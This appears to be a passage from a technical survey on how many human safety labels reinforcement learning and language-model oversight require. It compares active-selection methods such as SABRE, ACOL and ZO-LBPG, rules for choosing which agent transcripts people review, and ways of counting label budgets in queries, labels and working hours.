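$$\frac{H^4\,d_\Pi\,d_\theta^2\,d_{VC}\,\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\;+\;H\,d_\Pi\,n_{\text{Alg}}\!\left(\varepsilon/H^2,\ \delta\right).$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $A$ | Number of actions available in each state |
| $H$ | Number of steps in an episode |
| $\varepsilon$ | Allowed shortfall in reward per episode |
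| $\delta$ | Allowed probability of missing that target |
| $d_\Pi$ | Number of policies that together visit any set of states at least as often as any one allowed policy does |
| $d_\theta$ | Upper limit on the disagreement coefficient under every safe policy |
| $d_{VC}$ | VC dimension of the class of safety rules |
| $n_{\text{Alg}}$ | Episodes that the underlying training algorithm needs to come within a given shortfall |

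The two bounds differ mainly in how they depend on $\varepsilon$. Reducing the allowed shortfall from 0.1 to 0.001 triples the label bound but multiplies the first part of the episode bound by 100. The second part can grow even faster. With one standard algorithm for small state spaces, $n_{\text{Alg}}$ grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the same reduction means 10,000 times as many episodes. SABRE therefore makes most sense where simulation takes little compute and people's time is expensive.

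The disagreement coefficient is squared in the upper limit on the number of labels. This contributes a factor of 4 for threshold-like rules, but a factor of a million for an isolated interval of width 0.001. The actual number of labels may be much lower, but a limit that high doesn't guarantee any saving. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025), which studies classifiers that must work on several sources of data at once, also has a squared coefficient and warns that when the coefficient is large, the active method may need more labels than a passive one.

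### The SABRE experiment

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small artificial task with five steps per episode and four actions. The agent learned about safety slowly on one route with high reward and quickly on another with negative reward. The class of safety rules was linear, meaning each rule sums weighted features of the state and action and checks the sign of the total.

For linear rules, a computer can find the region of disagreement exactly. One linear program finds the highest total that any consistent rule gives to an action, and another finds the lowest. If these totals have opposite signs, the consistent rules disagree about the action.

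Across 7,000 episodes, SABRE took the low-reward route first and ended with a nearly optimal policy. It took no unsafe actions in any of five repetitions, while an ordinary algorithm trained on reward alone took many. SABRE requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. That is about 70 labels if those pairs include only the actions taken, or about 280 if they include all four actions in every visited state.

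The 0.2% doesn't measure what selection saved, because the comparison didn't include a version that labeled randomly chosen behaviors. With rules this simple, a few hundred labels chosen that way might also have worked well. The experiment guaranteed that the most important assumption, linearity, was true, because it used a linear rule to generate the labels.

### If the true safety rule is outside the class

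SABRE's safety guarantee requires the true rule to be in $\mathcal F$. Bennett and colleagues call this a major limitation.

Suppose a team assumes a single threshold on following distance, but the scale also has an isolated unsafe interval of width 0.001 below that threshold. Bisection uses ten labels, and probably none of them lands in the interval. Every threshold rule that fits those labels then marks the interval safe, so it is outside the region of disagreement and bisection never selects a point there. The 3,000 random labels that bisection made unnecessary would have had a 95% chance of hitting the interval and exposing the wrong assumption.

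The team could enlarge the class to allow for an isolated interval. That would put the interval back in the region of disagreement, along with nearly all the behavior that looked safe, and the team would again need around 1,000 labels. SABRE would also forbid the agent to take any disputed action, so with a class flexible enough to include every conceivable danger, the agent could only repeat actions that a labeler had already approved.

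Neural networks are flexible in this way, and we have no practical way to check whether all the networks that fit the labels would classify a new case the same way. Ensembles are used in place of the full set of consistent rules, but the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Auditing a random sample would give some protection against using a class of rules that is too small.

Theorists have also studied learning when no rule in the class is perfect. According to *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025), active learning cannot in general do much better than passive learning if nothing is known about how the labels arise. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proves that it still helps for every class of rules. The main term in the number of labels is multiplied by a factor proportional to the error rate of the best rule in the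 class, so the saving is large when that rule is nearly right and small when it is often wrong. But the learner only has to match the best rule's error rate. If that rule labels every bad merge safe, the learner can do the same and still meet the goal.

### Wrong answers and close calls

SABRE also assumes that every label is correct. A single wrong label removes the true rule from the consistent set, and later labels can't restore it. In the threshold example, a mistake on the first label leaves the final estimate on the wrong side of 0.5. If a labeler is right 95% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in ten labels is 40%. Asking three people each time and taking the majority reduces this to about 7%. This takes 30 labels in total, which is still a hundredth of the number needed with random selection.

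Repeating a question corrects labeling mistakes only if the mistakes are independent and the correct answer is the more common one. Bisection soon reaches drives so close to the threshold that people split almost evenly, so a majority vote of three is little better than a coin toss. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) lets the model decline to classify such cases, which makes exponential label savings possible again. For a driving agent, it would be sensible to treat the declined cases as unsafe.

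### SABRE's other assumptions

The remaining assumptions affect SABRE's cost and the quality of its final policy, but its safety doesn't depend on most of them.

- **A known safe policy.** Standing still works for a cleaning robot. Stopping on a highway does not, so a driving team would need something like a human driver ready to take over. This is the one assumption in the list on which safety depends.
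- **A reliable training algorithm.** The bounds assume an algorithm that can come close to the best policy for any reward. The experiment used Proximal Policy Optimization, a popular algorithm without that guarantee. If training fails, the agent explores poorly, but it still takes only allowed actions.
- **A small number of covering policies.** When the agent has a limited number of distinct states, $d_\Pi$ is at most that number. For a car surrounded by others at any position and speed, it could be enormous unless the traffic has some simpler underlying structure.
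- **A limited disagreement coefficient.** *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) gives conditions under which the coefficient stays finite for linear rules. The behavior must be spread out over a limited range, without sharp concentrations, and the true boundary must pass through it.

SABRE needs the coefficient to be bounded under every safe policy, including very cautious ones. If a policy stays in states where every action is harmless, the boundary doesn't pass through its behavior. The coefficient can then be infinite, because rules that wrongly mark any tiny part of those states as dangerous are all close to the truth. Bennett and colleagues give a version of their result for infinite coefficients, under a more complicated condition. Hanneke's 2011 paper shows that the coefficient can also change by a factor of up to 100 when a new policy makes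 every kind of behavior at most ten times more or less common.

### Asking only what could change the decision

SABRE tries to resolve all uncertainty about which actions are safe in the situations a safe policy might reach. This is unnecessary if the team only wants the best safe policy for one task. Lindner (2023), in *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argues for choosing queries that help find a good policy.

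*Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to safety limits. Its method, Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), chooses a car controller from a fixed list. Each controller's reward is given, but ACOL must learn from feedback whether the controller drives acceptably. Each query is one trial of one controller, so the unit of feedback is a trajectory. The trials run in a simulator, so unsafe driving does no harm.

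ACOL keeps a confidence interval for each controller's constraint value, with values above zero forbidden. Here is an invented example:

| Controller | Reward | Constraint interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | −0.6 to −0.2 | Allowed, but not the best |
| Weaves between lanes | 3 | −0.4 to 0.5 | Unknown, but cannot win |
| Brisk | 5 | −0.3 to −0.1 | Best controller known to be allowed |
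| Merges into small gaps | 7 | −0.2 to 0.3 | Unknown, and could win |
| Reckless | 9 | 0.4 to 0.9 | Forbidden |

Only the controller that merges into small gaps could still change the choice, so ACOL selects trials that narrow that controller's interval. ACOL ignores the controller that weaves between lanes, because the brisk controller is allowed and has a higher reward. A method that selected trials by greatest uncertainty would start with the weaving controller. ACOL stops when no remaining controller could change the choice, and returns the best one known to be allowed.

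Lindner and colleagues prove a lower limit on the number of queries, which is proportional to

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \max_{x}\ \frac{\lVert x\rVert^2_{A_\lambda^{-1}}}{(\phi^{\top}x)^2}.$$

Here $x$ describes a controller by its features, and $\phi^\top x$ is its true constraint value. The numerator measures how uncertain that value remains when the queries are divided among controllers in the proportions $\lambda$. The maximum covers only controllers whose reward is at least that of the best allowed one. Halving a controller's distance from the limit quadruples the number of queries it needs. In the worst case, the expression equals the number of features divided by the square of the smallest distance. With ten features, a smallest distance of 0.1 and measurement noise with a standard deviation of 1, it is 1,000, and 95% confidence takes at least about 4,200 queries. ACOL matches this worst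 case up to logarithmic factors, and it needs far fewer queries when most controllers are easy to rule out.

In one synthetic test, adding features irrelevant to the decision didn't change how many queries ACOL needed, but it increased the number needed by uniform selection and by a method that reduces uncertainty everywhere. In simulated driving with yes-or-no feedback, ACOL needed the fewest queries of the methods with a guarantee, but still about 100,000, which would take a person about 280 hours at ten seconds each. Replacing the proven confidence intervals with narrower, hand-tuned ones cut the number to about 1,000, or just under three hours. This version had no guarantee, although it always found the right controller once the intervals were above a certain width.

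#### When the task changes

ACOL leaves the weaving controller's safety unresolved. If the team later wants the car to pull over to the right, the rewards change, and that controller may become the most attractive. Its interval still includes zero, so a careful team would resume labeling. The risk is that someone treats the learned constraint as a finished cost model and trains a new policy on it.

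Lindner and colleagues found that constraints transfer well. When the goal changed or other cars blocked the road, a controller chosen under the original constraint still drove acceptably, while one trained with a penalty for bad driving needed the penalty adjusted each time. But because this comparison used the true constraint, it doesn't show that a constraint learned for one decision is accurate enough for another.

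The relevant questions can also change while the reward stays the same, because an agent in training keeps producing new behavior. ACOL doesn't account for this, since its list of controllers is complete from the start. It also assumes that the constraint is linear in known features, so it can't detect a danger that the features don't describe, just as bisection couldn't detect the isolated interval.

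### The cost of staying safe throughout training

ACOL saves labels partly because it is allowed to try unsafe controllers. In a small synthetic test, a version limited to controllers already known to be safe was particularly slow, and it got stuck on all the other tasks.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate a price for safety during training when all the information comes from people's judgments. Their algorithm, ZO-LBPG, improves a policy in small steps and keeps every policy it runs within the safety limits, with high probability. People judge whether individual trajectories are acceptable, and compare pairs of trajectories for helpfulness and harmlessness. To come within roughly $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy, the algorithm needs on the order of

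$$\varepsilon^{-8}+d^5\,\varepsilon^{-7}$$

human queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is now the number of adjustable parameters in the policy.

The first term is a product of three numbers. Training takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ steps. Each step needs about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ trajectories, because the algorithm must estimate its distance from each safety limit very precisely to avoid crossing it. Each trajectory needs about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ judgments. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ the first term alone is 100 million, and halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 256.

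Chen and colleagues emphasize that the leading term doesn't depend on $d$, but that term is larger than the second only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/d^5$. Even with only eight parameters, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about 0.00003.

The bound is an upper limit for one algorithm, which sends every trajectory it collects to the evaluators. A method that sent only selected trajectories might need far fewer judgments, but the paper doesn't study that.

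The guarantee depends on several further assumptions. The first policy must already satisfy every limit by some margin. People's answers must follow a known formula in which a safer trajectory is always more likely to get a favorable answer, which excludes dangers that people don't recognize. Small changes to the policy's parameters must have limited effects, and whenever the policy is near one or more safety limits, some change must move it away from all of them at once. Reaching the best safe policy also requires technical conditions on how well the policy can represent good behavior.

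Simulated evaluators supplied all the feedback in the experiments. On a task with six states, none of ZO-LBPG's policies broke a limit, while about two thirds of those from a competing method did. On a language model with eight adjustable parameters, ZO-LBPG again stayed within the limit. The competing method broke it 43.5% of the time but produced a more helpful model. Based on the stated batch sizes, each 300-step language-model run used about 157 million simulated judgments.

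"Safe" also has a weaker meaning here than in SABRE, which forbids every unsafe action. ZO-LBPG limits how unsafe a policy is on average across all its trajectories. A policy that caused a serious accident once in 10,000 runs could satisfy that limit at every step of training.

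## Selecting language-model outputs and agent transcripts for review

A language model's behavior is text. In each query, labelers usually review one answer from a chatbot, but for an agent that uses software tools they often review a whole transcript, which is a trajectory written out as messages, tool calls and their results.

Harm can be far rarer in language-model data than in the driving example, where 2% of trajectories were unsafe. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found hateful threats in 0.03% of random samples from OpenAI's traffic (*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*). At that rate, finding one takes about 3,300 random labels on average.

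Reading transcripts is also slow. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of fabricated information in industrial workflows, reviewers needed 8 to 12 minutes per transcript. In *Counsel* (2026), where people checked errors flagged by AI judges, a customer-service transcript took about 20 minutes and a data-analysis transcript about 30. At 20 minutes each, 500 transcript labels take 167 hours, whereas Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared 5,000 pairs of clips in about five hours. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of agents operating computers, took roughly 800 hours of human work, partly because three people labeled every transcript.

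Novelty is harder to define for text than for speeds and distances. Almost every transcript is unique word for word, so a table of exact matches would mark nearly all of them as new. Selection rules instead compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts. Similar texts get similar numbers. A team could apply SimHash to embeddings, but the result would depend on which texts the network places close together. Two conversations about a refund might have nearly the same embedding even if the agent checked the customer's identity in only one of them.

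### Choosing comparisons for a reward model

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Gleave and Irving (2022) calculate in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that one person working full-time would need about four years to make 100,000 such comparisons at five minutes each.

They tested whether selection could reduce that number. Their reward model judged summaries of Reddit posts and could be trained on up to 4,096 labels from a stored pool of about 93,000 human comparisons. For each label, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and selected one by uncertainty sampling with a single model, by disagreement within an ensemble, or by Thompson sampling, which takes the comparison that a randomly chosen member of the ensemble predicts to have the highest reward.

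None of these rules clearly beat random selection over five training runs. Gleave and Irving suggest that uncertainty sampling mostly picked ambiguous comparisons, which people answer almost at random.

Ensemble disagreement didn't help, though it should have avoided this problem. To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with those of a model trained on the full dataset, which let them calculate the true ambiguity of every comparison. The correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was only 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. They suspect the members were too alike. Each started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new final layer, so they probably shared many mistakes, like the four cost models that all rated the bad merge as safe. Starting from a pretrained model greatly reduces the number of labels needed, but it may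 weaken the disagreement that selection relies on.

Drawing only 16 candidates at a time is another limitation. It may not matter much for summaries, but if 0.03% of cases were harmful, only 0.5% of groups of 16 would contain a harmful case.

### Reward-model results from 2025 and 2026

Recent results are mixed. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on labels from AI judges. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The selection rule chose prompts for which the model was least certain what to write, then pairs of answers it rated furthest apart.

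The harmlessness tests covered four judges with three models each. The selection method and random selection each had the higher win rate against the original model in six of the twelve combinations. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection did better for all three models, in one case by 85% to 66%. The selection method also increased the time per training cycle from 9 seconds to 181. That is a large slowdown when an AI judge answers in seconds, but a small one if a person needs 20 minutes for each label.

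Active selection seemed to prevent some training failures. With two of the judges, random selection reduced the benchmark accuracy of one small model, Gemma-2B, by about 10 and 12 percentage points on average, while active selection left it almost unchanged. Each setting had only three runs, and the size of the loss varied greatly between them. In one collapse, the model produced only empty answers, yet a judge designed for safety still preferred them to the original model's answers more than 70% of the time.

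The rule in this study measured uncertainty about what to write, not about what a labeler would say. It was modeled on an earlier method that *ActiveDPO* (2025) had also tested. That method did well on a Gemma model but worse than random selection on Llama-2. ActiveDPO's own rule, which uses the model's gradients, beat random selection with the same number of labels.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared more rules. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote answers, a rule chose two of them, and an AI judge decided which was better. The resulting labels then trained a reward model and, separately, a chatbot. The table shows the improvement in benchmark score over the starting model:

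| Selection rule | Reward model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Pair with the largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.339 | +0.120 |

The paper treats differences below 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for chatbots as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair made no difference to the reward model and made the chatbot worse. Choosing a pair with a large gap between the two responses helped both, perhaps because the judge's answer is more reliable when one response is clearly better.

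The paper's main claim is that selection can match or beat other datasets with one sixth of the labels, but this result is for the chatbot. The reward model, which is closer to a cost model, needed about 40,000 labels to match the full dataset of about 60,000, or one third fewer. The judge scored truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, so the labels did not directly measure harm.

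Other researchers recommend different gaps. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) queries near-ties, on the grounds that they are the most ambiguous, and reports consistent gains over existing methods. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, prefer moderate gaps, also try to cover the range of embeddings, and report better results than other selection methods. Because studies report success with near-ties, moderate gaps and large gaps, a team has little basis for assuming that any one rule will save labels on a new task.

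### Finding rare harmful content

Selection has a much clearer advantage when the aim is to find rare harmful text. To build a classifier for such text, Markov and colleagues used its latest version in each round to score a large random sample of traffic. They then chose texts to label from three groups: random texts, texts with high scores for some kind of harm, and texts with scores close to 0.5.

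To test this mixture, they trained one classifier with it and another with random selection. Both started from 6,000 labeled public examples and went through three rounds, each with about 2,000 new labels chosen from 500,000 texts. The last column below applies the measured rates to one round:

| Content | Random selection | Active selection | Expected finds per 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | about 40% | 68 and 800 |
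| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 30 and 511 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 2 and 37 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 0.6 and 13 |

The classifier trained with active selection also improved more in every category. The experiment didn't measure how many randomly chosen examples labelers would have to label to match it, or which of the three groups contributed most. Some subcategories still had very few examples after several rounds of selection, so the team had a language model write more based on the existing ones and sent the new examples to labelers.

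In *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020) studied even rarer cases. One task was to find duplicate questions on Quora, where only about one in 300,000 of the 38 billion possible pairs was a duplicate. Another was to find sentences that answered a question, where about one in 53,000 pairs matched. The researchers simulated the labels from existing datasets and assumed that any pair not known to match was a non-match.

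| Selection rule | Duplicates found with 232,100 labels | Average precision | Answers found with 16,640 labels | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 2.8% | 1 | 1.3% |
| Most similar at the start | 16,422 | 25.1% | 169 | 8.2% |
| Highest current score | 103,181 | 32.4% | 757 | 15.1% |
| Most uncertain | 87,594 | 32.5% | 742 | 20.1% |

Average precision is high when a model ranks true matches above everything else. On the duplicate task, uncertainty sampling with 16,640 labels scored slightly higher on this measure than choosing the most similar pairs with 232,100 labels, about fourteen times as many. Choosing the most similar pairs was itself far better than random selection.

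### Why rarity raises the benefit

Suppose a share $b$ of all texts is harmful, and a selection rule picks out a share $r$ of the harmful texts and a share $f$ of the harmless ones. Compared with random selection, the harmful share of the selected texts is higher by a factor of

$$G=\frac{r}{r\,b+f(1-b)} .$$

Here are the results for an invented rule that picks out half of the harmful texts and 2% of the harmless ones:

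| Harmful share of all texts | Harmful share of selected texts | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 1.9 |
| 3.4% | 47% | 14 |
| 0.03% | 0.74% | 25 |

When half of all texts are harmful, even a perfect rule can only double the yield. As harm gets rarer, the gain approaches $r/f$, which is 25 here. Markov and colleagues measured a similar pattern, with gains of about 12 for all undesired content and 22 for hateful threats. Mussmann and colleagues' gains were far larger because nearly all of their non-matching pairs were obviously unrelated, which made $f$ tiny.

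This may also help explain why selection improves reward models so little. Any comparison of two answers has a winner, so there is no rare label to find.

Uncertainty sampling finds useful negative examples as well as more positive ones. Mussmann and colleagues trained a model on the same numbers of duplicates and non-duplicates as uncertainty sampling had collected, but chose the non-duplicates at random. Its average precision was 19.0%, compared with 32.5% for uncertainty sampling. The difference came from near misses, such as two questions on the same subject with different meanings. Training a moderation classifier likewise requires harmless texts that look harmful, such as a news report that quotes a threat.

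The rule has to search a very large pool to get these gains, because a small random subset probably contains nothing worth querying. Mussmann and colleagues could not score all 38 billion pairs, so they computed an embedding for each question and looked only at pairs with similar embeddings.

Mussmann and colleagues also had a good starting point, because duplicate questions tend to resemble each other even before training. Reviewers searching for an unknown danger have no similar clue. Mussmann and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Attenberg and Provost in which active learning did worse on other imbalanced tasks, mainly because a useful starting set was hard to find.

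If the classifier confidently rates some unfamiliar kind of harmful text as safe, the rule might pick out only 0.1% of it while still picking out 2% of harmless texts. The gain would then be 0.05, so labelers would see that kind of harm one twentieth as often as with random selection. The random texts in Markov and colleagues' mixture partly protect against this.

### Choosing uncertain cases from every cluster

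Another safeguard is to spread the queries over different kinds of text. Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani did this in *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios* (2024), using Reddit posts that a chatbot should handle carefully, such as posts about self-harm, medical problems or emergencies. They grouped about 11,000 unlabeled posts into clusters by their embeddings, then chose the posts in each cluster for which a classifier's predictions were least certain. A person labeled 100 posts over five rounds. They then used GPT-3.5 to write five variations of each labeled post and gave the variations the same label.

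The resulting 600 examples included 30 emergencies, compared with 12 when selecting at random, 24 by uncertainty alone and none by broad coverage alone. But each human label produced six examples, so 30 and 12 correspond to about five and two original posts, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The best classifier trained on the clustered selection had an F1 score of 71.6, compared with 67.2 for the same type of classifier trained on a random selection. (F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, here averaged over the categories.) Without the generated variations, the two scores were 64.3 and 64.2, and four other types of classifier gained between 0.1 and 9.2 points from clustering. The score of 71.6 therefore depends on both selection and text generation, and clustering gave a much less consistent benefit with human labels alone.

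### Which agent transcripts people should read

*Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) reports the most direct comparison for agents. It uses transcripts from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle airline and retail requests from simulated customers. Its rule checks for signs such as a customer rephrasing a request, an agent repeating itself, a failed tool call or an expression of thanks. The rule uses simple pattern matching, so it can scan every transcript without running another language model.

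Researchers selected 100 transcripts with a rule based on signals, 100 at random and 100 with at least ten customer messages. Three reviewers judged whether each transcript gave a developer a concrete idea for improving the agent, without knowing how it had been selected. At least two of the three said yes for 82% of the transcripts selected by signals, 74% of the long ones and 54% of the random ones. The difference between 82% and 74% could be due to chance.

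Signals therefore needed about a third fewer labels per useful transcript than random selection (1.22 compared with 1.85). Random selection found useful transcripts so often that even a perfect rule could have reduced labeling by only 46%. The rule also helped among runs that completed their task, where 67% of its choices were useful, compared with 41% of random ones. Some of these runs contained policy violations that a check of the final result would have missed. However, the rule cannot detect errors by an agent that is otherwise fluent and efficient.

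*TRACE* (2026) found a similar reduction in the labels needed to train a classifier that identifies what caused failures in systems combining people, AI and automatic controllers. The classifier needed 300 labels to reach an F1 score of 0.65 when trained on the most uncertain transcripts from a pool of 1,342, and 400 when trained on randomly selected ones.

In *OpenClawBench* (2026), people reviewed 300 agent transcripts and judged 25 abnormal. The benchmark's preliminary labels had flagged all 25, along with 20 that the reviewers considered normal. Reviewing only the 45 flagged transcripts would have found every abnormal one in this sample with 85% fewer human labels. However, in 20 of the 25, the agent lacked some capability, which isn't necessarily dangerous.

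None of these studies measured how many unsafe transcripts a selection rule finds compared with random reading.

Practical guides offer more rules, without measured yields. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests looking at errors, runs close to a step limit and successes that took suspiciously few steps. hamel.dev's *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* covers several others and warns about their blind spots. The table combines their advice with the weaknesses that follow from each rule:

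| Rule | What it may find | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and runs near a step limit | Broken tools and loops | Harm in a run that goes smoothly |
| Suspiciously quick successes | Unintended shortcuts | Shortcuts that take a normal number of steps |
| High scores from a failure classifier | More cases of known problems | Problems the classifier has not learned |
| Negative user feedback | Problems that users notice | Problems that users don't report |
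| Examples from each cluster | A variety of topics | Harm that the embedding doesn't separate |
| Random choice | Any common problem | Most rare problems |

Reviewers can also be shown only part of a transcript. *Seven simple steps* recommends reading some transcripts in full but only the beginning and end of others, or about five turns on either side of an important moment. This lets people cover more runs in the same time, but an action may look harmless in a short excerpt even though an instruction 50 turns earlier prohibited it.

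## Setting, scheduling and counting the label budget

A label budget can mean a number of queries, labels or working hours. These numbers can differ greatly, as Chirra and colleagues' tests of RLSF show. The table gives the average number of trajectories per run on each of their tasks. A script supplied all the labels in these tests.

| Task | Trajectories shown | One label covers | Total labels |
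|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 890 | 500-step trajectory | 890 |
| Car Circle | 1,063 | 500-step trajectory | 1,063 |
| Blocked Swimmer | 647 | 1,000-step trajectory | 647 |
| Biased Pendulum | 3,939 | 1,000-step trajectory | 3,939 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,113 | 1,000-step trajectory | 4,113 |
| Hopper | 1,925 | 1,000-step trajectory | 1,925 |
| Walker2d | 4,170 | 1,000-step trajectory | 4,170 |
| Point Goal | 7,892 | State | 7.9 million |
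| Car Goal | 3,867 | State | 3.9 million |
| Point Push | 6,409 | State | 6.4 million |
| Car Push | 3,368 | State | 3.4 million |
| Driving, blocked road | 6,242 | State | 624,000 |
| Driving, two lanes | 2,912 | State | 291,000 |
| Driving, lane change | 3,511 | State | 351,000 |

Point Goal, in which a robot must reach a target without hitting obstacles, took about nine times as many trajectories as Point Circle but nearly 9,000 times as many labels. The totals assume full-length runs, but drives ended early if the car crashed or reached the end of the road, so the driving totals are upper limits.

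Other control experiments used different units again, and most relied on data or human work that the label count leaves out:

| Experiment | Labels | One label covers | Not in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines of Chirra and colleagues | Around 10,000 | Trajectory | Nothing comparable |
| Li and colleagues, robots and driving | Up to 20,000 queries per method | Trajectories, compared and marked safe or unsafe | An agent trained on the true cost, which produced most of the data |
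| Singh and colleagues, real robot | 25, 50 or 75 | One camera image | 80 example images of success per task |
| Rahtz and colleagues, 3D game | 700 sketches, about 10 hours | 50-step clip | 160 hours of people exploring the game |

Label budgets are also hard to compare as percentages. SABRE's 0.2% of state-action pairs was at most a few hundred labels, but 0.2% of a long training run could be millions.

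### From labels to working hours

Suppose a person watches Point Circle at 50 steps per second and takes five seconds to answer. Each trajectory then takes 15 seconds, and all 890 take about 3.7 hours.

For Point Goal, suppose each state label takes 3.6 seconds, the average time that Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed to compare two clips. Labeling one trajectory of 1,000 states then takes an hour, and labeling the whole budget takes 7,892 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. A person could instead play each run at a tenth of normal speed and hold down a key whenever the robot touches an obstacle. At 200 seconds per run, the total falls to about 440 hours. This better labeling tool cuts the time 18-fold without changing which trajectories the person sees.

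Labelers can spend more time waiting than labeling. In *RIME* (2024), which studies learning from unreliable preferences, five people each trained a simulated one-legged robot by comparing clips. Each person spent about 5 minutes on comparisons, but the whole process took about 20 because training and labeling alternated. With 40 hours of labeler time and 15 seconds per label, a team could collect 9,600 labels if no one had to wait. If labelers spent the same share of their time waiting as in that experiment, the team would get only 2,400.

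Labeling took up an even smaller share of the time on the real robot. Training runs lasted one and a half to four hours, with one image to label every two and a half to five minutes. A person who had to stay nearby would spend hours there to do a few minutes of labeling.

Estimates of time per label can also be quite inaccurate. Rahtz and colleagues report about 90 seconds per sketch, or 17.5 hours for 700 sketches, but they list only 10 hours of sketching in total, or about 51 seconds each. Either way, sketching was a small part of the 170 hours of human work. Halving the 10 hours through better selection would have saved only 3% of that total. A team in that position would gain more by reducing the exploration data it needs.

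### Baselines with every trajectory labeled

Chirra and colleagues compared RLSF with two methods that received feedback on every trajectory. SIM uses the labels to imitate trajectories that are safe and earn a high reward, and SDM uses them to imitate safe trajectories while pursuing reward separately.

On Point Circle, RLSF's final policy broke the safety rule on 1.9% of steps, compared with 11.4% for SDM and 35.2% for SIM. All three methods received one label per trajectory, but RLSF used roughly a tenth as many labels as the other two. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because RLSF also learns from its labels in a completely different way. It might have done just as well with 890 randomly chosen trajectories, or much better with labels for every trajectory.

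On Point Goal, RLSF did better than the baselines (a reward of 24.7, compared with 10.9 for SIM and 1.6 for SDM), but it used hundreds of times as many labels. SIM and SDM learned only whether each trajectory's total cost was within the limit, which makes around 10,000 labels, while RLSF received 7.9 million. Chirra and colleagues nevertheless describe the baselines as having the advantage of extra feedback.

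The experiments don't include a baseline of RLSF with every trajectory labeled, which would show how much performance the method loses by skipping familiar behavior. The equal-budget comparison with random selection keeps the learning method fixed, but it tests only one budget per task.

### PbCRL and the unit given to RLSF

Li and colleagues call their method Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL). It trains a cost model on comparisons between trajectories and on safe or unsafe marks, and pushes the predicted cost of unsafe trajectories well above the limit so that the model doesn't underestimate rare disasters. On the robot and driving tasks, every method had the same maximum of 20,000 queries, which a script answered. These are the robot results, averaged over five runs:

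| Task | Cost limit | PbCRL reward | PbCRL true cost | RLSF reward | RLSF true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,367 | 4.7 | 2,084 | 3.3 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 2,659 | 4.6 | 2,415 | 3.7 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,247 | 4.9 | 4,816 | 4.1 |
| Goal | 20 | 23.4 | 18.5 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| Push | 35 | 3.2 | 34.9 | 1.1 | 20.1 |
| Button | 40 | 8.7 | 37.5 | −2.0 | 4.3 |

Both methods stayed within every limit. RLSF was far too cautious on the last three tasks and gave up most of the reward. On Goal, its cost model predicted a cost of 89.5 when the true cost was 8.2.

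The appendix attributes this overestimate to trajectory-level segments, which implies that RLSF received one label for each 1,000-step run. Chirra and colleagues had used state labels on Goal and Push, where one collision would otherwise mark all 1,000 states unsafe. They had already found that longer segments significantly reduced performance on Point Goal. With state labels and a looser cost limit of 40, their agent earned 24.7 on that task, close to the 26.2 earned by their best agent trained on the true cost.

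So PbCRL makes much better use of trajectory labels on these tasks, which is valuable given how much work state labels take. The results are little evidence for or against novelty sampling. PbCRL hardly depends on selection, since 18,000 of its 20,000 queries used trajectories drawn at random. However, those trajectories came from an agent trained on the true cost, so they probably included plenty of behavior near the safety limit. A team that didn't know the true cost wouldn't have such an agent.

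### Measuring what selection saves

A fair test would find the number of labels that each selection rule needs to reach the same true safety and the same reward. It could work like this:

1. Keep the cost model, training algorithm, starting data, amount of training and unit of labeling the same for every rule. The unit matters because segment length can have a larger effect than selection, as *LEMUR* found.
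2. Set a target before starting, such as a true cost within the limit and at least 90% of the reward of an agent trained on the true cost.
3. Train several agents with each rule at each of several budgets, including random selection and full labeling.
4. For each rule, find the smallest budget at which enough of the agents meet the target.
5. Convert the result to hours, counting waiting time, starting examples and any labels used to check the model.

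Here are invented results for the driving agent, with five training runs in each cell:

| Trajectory labels | Runs on target, random selection | Runs on target, novelty sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 1 |
| 500 | 1 | 4 |
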